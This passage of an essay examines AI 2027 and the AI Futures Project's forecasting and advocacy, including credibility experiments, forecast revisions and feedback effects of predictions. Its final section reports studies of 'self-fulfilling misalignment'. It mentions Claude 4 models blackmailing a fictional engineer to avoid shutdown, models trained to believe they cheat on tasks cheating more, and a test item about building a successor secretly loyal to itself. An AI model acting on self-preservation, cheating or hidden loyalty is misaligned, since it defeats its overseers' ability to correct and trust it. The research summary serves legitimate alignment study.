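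Beall and colleagues, including Kotcher, filled some of these gaps. In late 2015 they had 2,453 Americans read part of a newspaper op-ed by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. One version only described the danger. Another added a mild policy, such as putting up signs about hand washing, and a third added a controversial one, such as compulsory flu shots every year. Readers then rated Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale. The table gives the change in that rating compared with the version that only described the danger, with figures from Beall, Myers and colleagues (2019), in *Correction*. The last column gives how controversial a separate group had found the third version's policy.

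| Topic | Mild policy | Controversial policy | How controversial (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 | 3.17 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 | 3.50 |
| Climate change | +0.30 | −0.01 | 3.82 |
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 | 4.10 |

Only advocating compulsory flu shots, which people had rated the most controversial policy, clearly reduced Wilson's credibility. Advocating either severe-weather policy or the mild climate policy clearly raised it, and the other changes could be due to chance. Four topics are too few to establish a rule, but the results fit the idea that advocacy does little harm to an expert's credibility unless the policy is very contentious.

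Readers noticed that Wilson was trying to persuade them, and they didn't seem to mind. On flu and climate change, those who thought he wanted more strongly to persuade rated him slightly more credible. But the op-ed on compulsory shots also made readers less likely to think that he wanted to inform or serve the public, and readers who did think so tended to rate him more credible. This evidence suggests that Plan A can admit to campaigning as long as readers believe the campaign is for everyone's benefit.

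Being open about advocacy also helps. Beall and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some people to expect climate scientists to inform and others to expect them to persuade. A persuasive message increased trust among people who expected persuasion and reduced it among people who expected information. An informative message had the opposite effects. The label "a recommendation, not a prediction" therefore probably protects the group's credibility. The risk is greater when forecasters call a document a forecast but readers come to see it as persuasion.

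Supporting a political party seems to damage credibility more than supporting a policy. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment in which some Americans learned of the endorsement and others did not. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* less and became slightly more likely to think that American scientists in general were uninformed and biased. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not detectably rise. Plan A doesn't endorse a candidate, but its authors might still lose one party's trust if the other party's candidate endorsed the plan, whether or not they wanted the endorsement.

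### What the public wants from experts

Cologna, Mede and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023 for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025). Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country had low trust overall. In most countries, most people agreed that scientists should engage more in society and policymaking.

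*Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries* reports how people rated the statement "Scientists should be more involved in the policy-making process". Someone can agree with it and want scientists to answer officials' questions rather than campaign, so agreement is weaker support for advocacy than it may seem. In the same survey, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most scientists were honest. A small nonprofit that forecasts superintelligence also can't assume that people will trust it as they trust a university laboratory.

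A minority of people object to scientists having any contact with politics. *They never appear on TV*, a study of how people in Germany and South Africa see prominent scientists, includes a respondent who trusted only those "NEVER associated with politics or politicians". Scientists who stay out of politics also face suspicion. *There is not one public* cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 32% of Americans thought the best available science influenced climate researchers' findings most of the time. So a forecaster who keeps quiet about policy can't count on readers to think she is neutral.

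Colleagues also judge an expert's credibility. *Advocacy*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, describes a fear that campaigning will make peers doubt a scientist's ability to work objectively. The experiments on the public don't address this fear. Peers' doubts may matter more in AI forecasting, where general readers can't check a model of AI progress and have to rely on other forecasters to do it.

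### How AI 2027 has held up

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, told a conference that prominent forecasters have little reason to give numbers (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). "The best they can do is tie," he said, and if they are wrong they lose status. Phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%, are safer for them. The AI Futures Project took the greater risk of publishing numbers that others can check.

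In early 2026 the group graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, such as the prediction that companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants but few people would use them. *AI 2027* was wrong about the race between American companies, because it put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals and the real gap was two months at most.

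At 65% of the predicted speed, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and January 2027 become about 32. The progression from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes all of 2027 in the scenario, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, and adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The AI Futures Project predicted faster progress than occurred. It may have wanted to alarm people, or it may have been too impressed by recent progress, and one year of results can't show which. One of its errors has an innocent explanation. The project says it overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025 because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had not yet published a study suggesting that AI tools could slow programmers down.

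The group's scoring of its own predictions is also evidence against deliberate bias. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. Weighting all 15 equally gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred to average by category, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and led with the less flattering result of 65%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

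These grades are little help in judging the prediction that matters most for policy, that superintelligent AI would turn on people. A reader of the grading post observed that benchmark scores and revenue can be graded strictly, but nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. A good record on dates therefore doesn't resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about estimates of catastrophe.

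Bias can also come from choosing which forecast to dramatise. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) co-wrote the timelines forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures Project's forecasters did. The disagreement was public, but far more people read a story than its supplements, and the story followed the faster forecast.

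### Changes of mind in both directions

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) lists the median dates for AGI that the group's two main forecasters have given over time. A selection follows.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
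| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo had changed his dates by even more before this. In 2018 his forecasts implied a median of roughly 2070, and by November 2020 he thought there was a 50% chance of passing the "point of no return" by 2030.

In the year after *AI 2027* made them famous, both men moved their forecasts to later dates, even though critics could use every delay to dismiss the scenario. A small part of this shift was automatic, because each year without AGI rules out the earliest possible dates. But Kokotajlo's median moved by almost two and a half years in about nine months, so most of his shift came from changing his mind.

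This is fairly good evidence that the group doesn't choose its dates to suit its reputation. The later dates were less clearly against its interests. By then the group was writing Plan A, in which the deal with China begins around 2029. If superintelligence arrived in 2027, the plan would come too late, so the group had some reason to welcome longer timelines. It would have been hard to predict which way advocacy would bias its forecasts.

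The order of the changes is a little more suspicious, because all four of Kokotajlo's between February 2025 and January 2026 made his median later. A forecaster who uses all her evidence has already made any predictable change, so nobody should be able to guess the direction of her next one. His four changes may mean that he was slow to give up his earlier view, although such a run is not very unusual when the same kind of news keeps arriving. Lifland moved from 2032 to 2031 and then to 2033 within eight months, the last time partly because the group had corrected its model.

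### The most likely year and the median

Much of the public confusion came from two ways of summarising a forecast. The mode is the most likely single year, and the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. Her mode is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029, when the probabilities add up to 50%.

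*AI 2027* depicted the mode. In November 2025 the group added its note to the website to explain this, then published the January post because newspapers were still getting it wrong. Several, including the Guardian, compared the old mode with a new median or something like it, which exaggerated the delay. They also attributed the default date on the group's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's assumptions. Some articles wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.

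The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, since it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Its forecasters can also be casual about the difference between a median and a mode. Lifland told AXRP in August 2026 that they had tried to depict what was most likely, and that "we could debate about whether that means the median or the mode or whatever".

Forecasts of AGI usually have a long tail, because it might take many decades but can't arrive in the past, so the mode tends to come earlier than the median. A writer who depicts the mode will therefore usually depict the more alarming date without stating anything false. AI 2027 also had an innocent reason for its date, since Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began the first draft in January 2024 and moved to 2028 only two months before publication. But the team kept the earlier date, put it in the title,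 and left the medians to a footnote. This is the clearest case in the group's record of presentation favouring urgency, and it happened before the group was promoting any policy.

### Too much forecasting

Some people who share the group's fears complain instead that it spent too long on detailed scenarios and should have spent more time meeting officials, building a presence in Washington and planning for a sudden change in political will. Many details in a scenario are impossible to predict, and many would not change what an official does even if she knew them.

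On the same panel as Tetlock, Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that researchers often begin with the academic literature and should instead begin with the questions policymakers ask. For example, a senator deciding how to vote on a chip registry has more use for a forecast of how many chips smugglers would divert without the registry than for a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

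This criticism fits *AI 2027* better than Plan A, which the group has since condensed into a one-page summary. Even for *AI 2027* it is too strong, because a forecast can interest officials enough that they agree to a meeting. But if the forecaster then has nothing to suggest, the officials will get suggestions from somebody else. A forecaster who stays silent to protect her credibility should count this as a drawback.

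### Dividing the work

One way to keep forecasts and advice apart is to have different people produce them. GO-Science did this in *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five futures and leaves government departments to test their own policies against them. The scenarios assume that the British government doesn't intervene, so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. GO-Science also declined to estimate how likely each future is. That protects it from accusations of exaggerating the danger, but officials can't tell from the scenarios whether to spend more on preparing for "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows, or "Take-Off", where misaligned systems pose severe risks.

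Forecasters still make judgements when they leave out policy advice. For its first set of scenarios, GO-Science combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gave 32 possible futures. It discarded the implausible ones, and experts chose the five they considered most diverse and informative from the remaining 13. One key finding of the 2026 edition is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm without government intervention, which a minister would reasonably read as a reason to intervene.

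The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used a similar method. *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to an intelligence explosion. It keeps its general lessons for policymakers outside the stories, and *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the scenarios as a separate paper. Readers can therefore use the scenarios even if they reject the lessons.

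To choose its stories, the Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI automates AI research, and removed any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. One combination it left out has powerful models that anyone can download but no large-scale misuse. The Centre openly says it did this "not because it is unlikely", but because stories about misuse are more relevant to policy decisions. That may be sensible for planning, but a reader who takes the ten endings as a sample of what could happen will think open models are more dangerous than the Centre's researchers do.

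The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting separated forecasting from advice more sharply. It supplied forecasts on five AI topics, including autonomous weapons and effects on the workforce, and ran a competition for other people to write the advice. Entrants set out the main options and a recommendation, using a four-page template modelled on what British officials give ministers. Judges with experience in government, defence and AI policy graded the 29 entries. The organiser complained that most work on AI safety identifies and publicises problems but rarely helps an official who has 15 minutes for a document and must advise a minister within two days.

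Under this arrangement, the advisers can't adjust the forecast to suit their advice, and the forecasters have no recommendation to defend. The forecasters still influence the advice by choosing the five topics. They also make only one of the two predictions that advice requires. The organiser said that policy means predicting what the future is likely to be and then predicting how an intervention would change it. The advisers have to make the second prediction, a conditional forecast, if the forecasters don't.

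The AI Futures Project does both forecasting and advocacy, but mostly in separate documents. In December 2025 its blog published Marsh's policy recommendations under his own name, and three weeks later it published a new model of AI timelines by Kokotajlo, Lifland and two colleagues. Since then the group has also labelled its dates more carefully. The August 2026 forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who dislikes Plan A can use them without assuming anyone will adopt it. But if companies or governments slow down and AGI arrives later than forecast, critics won't be able to tell how much of the difference came from forecasting error.

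Publishing the forecast and the recommendations in separate documents does most to reduce readers' suspicions and solution aversion. It does less to reduce bias, because the same people write both documents and know what they hope to recommend.

That bias is most likely to matter in the conditional forecasts. We will eventually be able to check forecasts of when AGI arrives, but not forecasts of how Plan A would go if governments never try it. Lifland gives a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan A, compared with 25% in a race. This estimate supports the recommendation most directly, yet it is the least likely to be corrected by events. The group could ask forecasters who had no part in the plan to make the same estimates. FutureSearch would be a natural choice because it has already disagreed with the group by a factor of three.

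## Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change the outcome it predicts. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear a false rumour that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. He also recognised the opposite case, in which a prediction stops itself from coming true. For example, if farmers read a forecast of a wheat glut next year, many of them may plant something else and so prevent the glut.

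The AI Futures Project hoped that the warning in *AI 2027* would prevent the outcome it described. Some critics think such warnings are more likely to bring about what they predict, either by encouraging an arms race or by teaching AI models to behave like the villains in their training data.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

A forecast can be correct even if publishing it changes the outcome. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and an article on election polls by Herbert Simon both showed this in 1954. Simon considered a pollster whose published figure leads some voters to join the winning side or rally to the underdog. If the pollster knows how voters react, he can look for a figure that will be right once they have reacted.

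Such a figure exists as long as the reaction has no sudden jumps. The true probability can't be below the forecaster's figure if she publishes 0%, or above it if she publishes 100%. So as she raises her figure from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal at some point.

Suppose warnings about an AI catastrophe lead governments to take precautions, so that publishing probability p makes the true probability 0.6 − 0.5p. A correct forecast must satisfy

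p = 0.6 − 0.5p,

which gives 1.5p = 0.6, or p = 0.4. Now suppose that warnings make a catastrophe more likely, and the true probability is 0.2 + 0.5p. A correct forecast must satisfy

p = 0.2 + 0.5p,

which gives 0.5p = 0.2, and p is again 0.4.

| Published probability | True probability if warnings prompt precautions | True probability if warnings do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% |
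| 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 60% | 30% | 50% |
| 80% | 20% | 60% |
| 100% | 10% | 70% |

Publishing an accurate forecast can make things worse. The only correct forecast is 40% in both cases. If governments act as though the risk were zero when they see no forecast, publishing 40% lowers the risk from 60% to 40% where warnings prompt precautions, but raises it from 20% to 40% where warnings do harm.

She might also be tempted to lie, which would work only as long as readers believed her. If warnings prompt precautions, claiming that catastrophe is certain would cut the risk to 10%. If warnings do harm, claiming that there is no danger would keep the risk at 20%.

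Even an honest forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast. A pollster can learn this over many elections, but someone forecasting a catastrophe has no earlier catastrophes to learn from. More than one forecast may also be correct. Merton's bank survives or fails according to what everyone expects, so a forecaster whom all the depositors believed would be right whichever outcome she predicted, and she would be deciding what happened to the bank.

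### A forecast for each policy

A government can use a forecast for each policy choice to see how to lower the risk, which it can't do with a single figure such as 40%. Eli Lifland's estimates imply a 28% chance of takeover by misaligned AI if the American government attempts Plan A, and 75% if it races. If those were the only two options, and the government had a 10% chance of attempting Plan A, the overall risk would be 0.1 × 28% + 0.9 × 75%, or about 70%. If this forecast alarmed readers and they raised the chance of Plan A to 20%, the risk would fall to about 66%.

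The overall forecast has become wrong because people acted on it, but the forecasts for the two policies can both still be right. Lifland can make those two forecasts without guessing how persuasive he will be. Publishing them could still affect the outcome, since Chinese officials who read that Plan A would work might bargain harder over its terms, but they depend much less than the overall forecast on who reads them.

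Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, tried this approach with the Future of Life Institute in the spring of 2023. At a two-day workshop, about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various developments with and without particular policies. One question was whether AI agents would start improving themselves by rewriting the software that surrounds a language model and lets it act. The median forecast was 90% if the United States did not restrict language models from calling themselves through their APIs (the interfaces that let other programs use a model), and 67% if it did.

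Participants gave such restrictions a 7% chance of existing by 2027, which implies an overall risk of about 88%. If advocates could raise the chance of restrictions by ten percentage points, the overall risk would fall by 2.3 points. Adding a ban on openly releasing the most powerful models would lower the chance of self-improvement a little further, to 60%. Even if these numbers are wrong, an advocate would still need to show how much advocacy raises the chance of restrictions and how much restrictions lower the risk.

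The numbers are weak evidence. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the forecasts as fully authoritative. But the exercise revealed a possible drawback of government limits on computing power. Participants put the chance of more than ten organisations being at the frontier of AI in 2030 at 51%, but at 68% with such limits, because the leading companies could no longer pull ahead by buying more computing power. More competitors could mean a more intense race, though the group that studied the question expected the slowdown caused by the limits to matter more.

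Comparing forecasts for different policies can also exaggerate a policy's effects. At the workshop, the estimated chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 was 30% if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first and 10% if it didn't. Limits would therefore be evidence that a catastrophe had already happened, and a careless reader might conclude that the limits had caused it. Lifland's estimates could instead make Plan A look more effective than it is. An American government willing to attempt Plan A is probably more worried about AI, and perhaps more competent, than one that races. Some of the gap between 28% and 75% may come from the kind of government rather than the plan, unless he imagined the same government making each choice.

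### Talk of a race with China

Richard Ngo's objection to Plan A's account of a race with China resembles Merton's example of a bank run. Depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, and a government that would prefer to slow down may race because it expects its rival to race. Suppose America and China would each slow down only if they thought the other was at least 60% likely to do so. If both believed a forecaster who put that likelihood at 30%, neither would slow down, but at 80% both would.

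Ngo prefers the message that nobody can win the race. Officials who believed it would have no reason to race, even if they were sure that China would.

Kokotajlo, who partly concedes Ngo's point, started from the race because Washington already believed in it. Officials certainly heard about it from others first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a message to President Trump from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, saying that "America Must Win the AI War". In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The technology industry has repeated this in newspaper advertisements and white papers. A nonprofit's scenario adds little to such a campaign, and if the scenario had left out China, officials would have had only the industry's version.

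But a scenario may have more influence on the few powerful people who read it closely. In a 2025 interview, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times* asked JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Everyone dies in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, Americans and Chinese alike, and its lesson is much the same as the one Ngo wants to teach. Vance may have held his view of China long before he read the scenario, but reading it evidently hadn't changed his mind.

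In Plan A, the deal with China comes before serious domestic regulation, an order Kokotajlo told Lawfare he possibly regretted. People who favour a hard line on China insist on that order, and readers of the scenario would see events follow it.

Nobody has tested whether reading about a race makes officials keener to race. In the small study of a LessWrong channel, imagining a Chinese breakthrough may have raised people's estimates of cooperation, which is weak evidence against such an effect. Ngo's objection seems stronger against *AI 2027*, which depicted a close race and recommended nothing, than against Plan A. Reading that China is two months behind gives an official a reason to hurry, but if she also reads that China would probably accept limits that both sides could verify, she has a reason to propose them.

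The low odds of Plan A could undo some of this. The 5–20% estimate accounts for the chance that America never makes an offer, but an official could easily misread it as the chance that China would accept one. A separate forecast of China's response would prevent that mistake.

### Stories of hostile AI as training data

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, including novels about murderous robots and essays about how AI might deceive people. Researchers use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the idea that a model could learn from such text that AIs are expected to behave badly, and then behave that way. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, says in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that it is still "pretty hypothetical". If it turned out to be a serious problem, a detailed scenario like *AI 2027* would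 be an obvious possible cause.

A model first learns to predict text, in pretraining. In post-training, developers reward it for answers they like and for solving problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* answered this charge in 2025 by arguing that a model's values come mostly from the later stages of training. For example, Anthropic's Claude 4 didn't behave like the Terminator, and it seemed to share its maker's interest in animal rights, which most internet text doesn't reflect. The group expected the problem-solving stage to matter more over time and to cause other trouble by making models care too much about success.

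The reply also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment. Researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents reporting that Claude constantly cheats on its tasks, and another on documents reporting that it never does. The version trained on the first set cheated more, but even simple post-training aimed at the model's behaviour removed most of the effect.

The AI Futures Project also wrote that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". It said that if stories did turn out to matter, AI companies could filter them out of the training data, which would be much easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the danger. Companies could also train models on a million stories in which AIs behave well. Scott Alexander, who helped write the reply, also gave a grant towards testing that suggestion. *Examples of self fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes his announcement of $5,000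 for Aaron Silverbook to produce about 5,000 novels about AI going well.

In the most direct test, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced tempting choices. The AIs chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

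Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, based on a passage in *AI 2027* where an AI called Agent-4 designs its successor, the model had to choose between making its own successor loyal to its developers' goals and making it secretly loyal to itself. The invented documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

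| Text about AI in training | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

In this experiment, positive text more than offset the negative text already on the web. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs was also trained on all the usual warnings and science fiction, yet it chose better than the model whose training data included almost nothing about AI. None of the four models was trained on both sets of invented documents, so the experiment didn't show the effect of equal amounts of good and bad examples.

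It also supports the "drop in the ocean" argument. The documents about misaligned AI totaled about 5.5 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and they raised misaligned choices by six points on matching questions and not at all on the others. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2027* is about 50 pages long, which is perhaps 35,000 tokens, so it would take roughly 160,000 texts of that length to match the documents. The scenario's many imitators and commentators have added more text, but hardly that much.

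Post-training reduced the differences between the models but didn't remove them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AI. Oddly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But adding the text about misaligned AI only near the end of pretraining did leave a model more misaligned after post-training.

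These models were small by current standards and answered questions with two options. Later experiments tested larger models in more realistic situations. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The company trained one copy on 230,000 of the positive documents from Tice and colleagues, another on 230,000 of the negative ones, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training.

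On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller than before. In chat tests, such as those for deceiving users, the copies trained on positive and negative documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. On tests that involved carrying out tasks, the average differences disappeared. OpenAI suggested that training on either kind of document about misalignment might make the subject more prominent to a model, which might help it learn good behaviour later. If so, training on warnings might improve a model's behaviour.

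Anthropic found more evidence that the stories in a model's training data affect its behavior. In tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training had mostly covered conversations, and that a model acting on its own in an unfamiliar situation fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, probably from science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

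In 2025, a reader of the AI Futures Project's reply objected that models might do this. The Project had pointed to Claude 4's ordinary good behaviour in the reply, but that doesn't answer the objection. A chatbot can be polite in millions of conversations and still follow a bad example in a situation its developers never trained it for. A superintelligence would presumably meet many such situations.

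Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the examples by training a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training. The researchers didn't remove science fiction from the training data, so their explanation of the original behaviour remains a guess. Post-training on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas also cut Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to about 1%.

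The latest experiment suggests that the effect of positive text is more fragile than it seemed. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a fair-minded charter or by choosing the lowest price. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the training examples (2%) instead favoured the lowest price, it followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation.

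Choosing crews is very different from deciding whether to blackmail someone, and Baines and colleagues ran most versions of the experiment only once. But the result supports the AI Futures Project's view that a little post-training can outweigh a great deal of pretraining. That makes hostile stories less worrying, but it also means companies can't rely on friendly ones.

Whether positive text offsets negative text depends on the test. It clearly did on Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, and it reduced blackmail in Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI found no consistent advantage over negative text in chat or in tasks. These results aren't a good reason for forecasters to keep quiet, or much of a reason to add a happy ending, because a single scenario makes up very little of a model's training data however it ends, and AI companies can generate positive documents by the million. Those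 documents can still describe the danger. Many of the ones that worked for Tice and colleagues described an AI that considered the harmful action and then chose not to take it.
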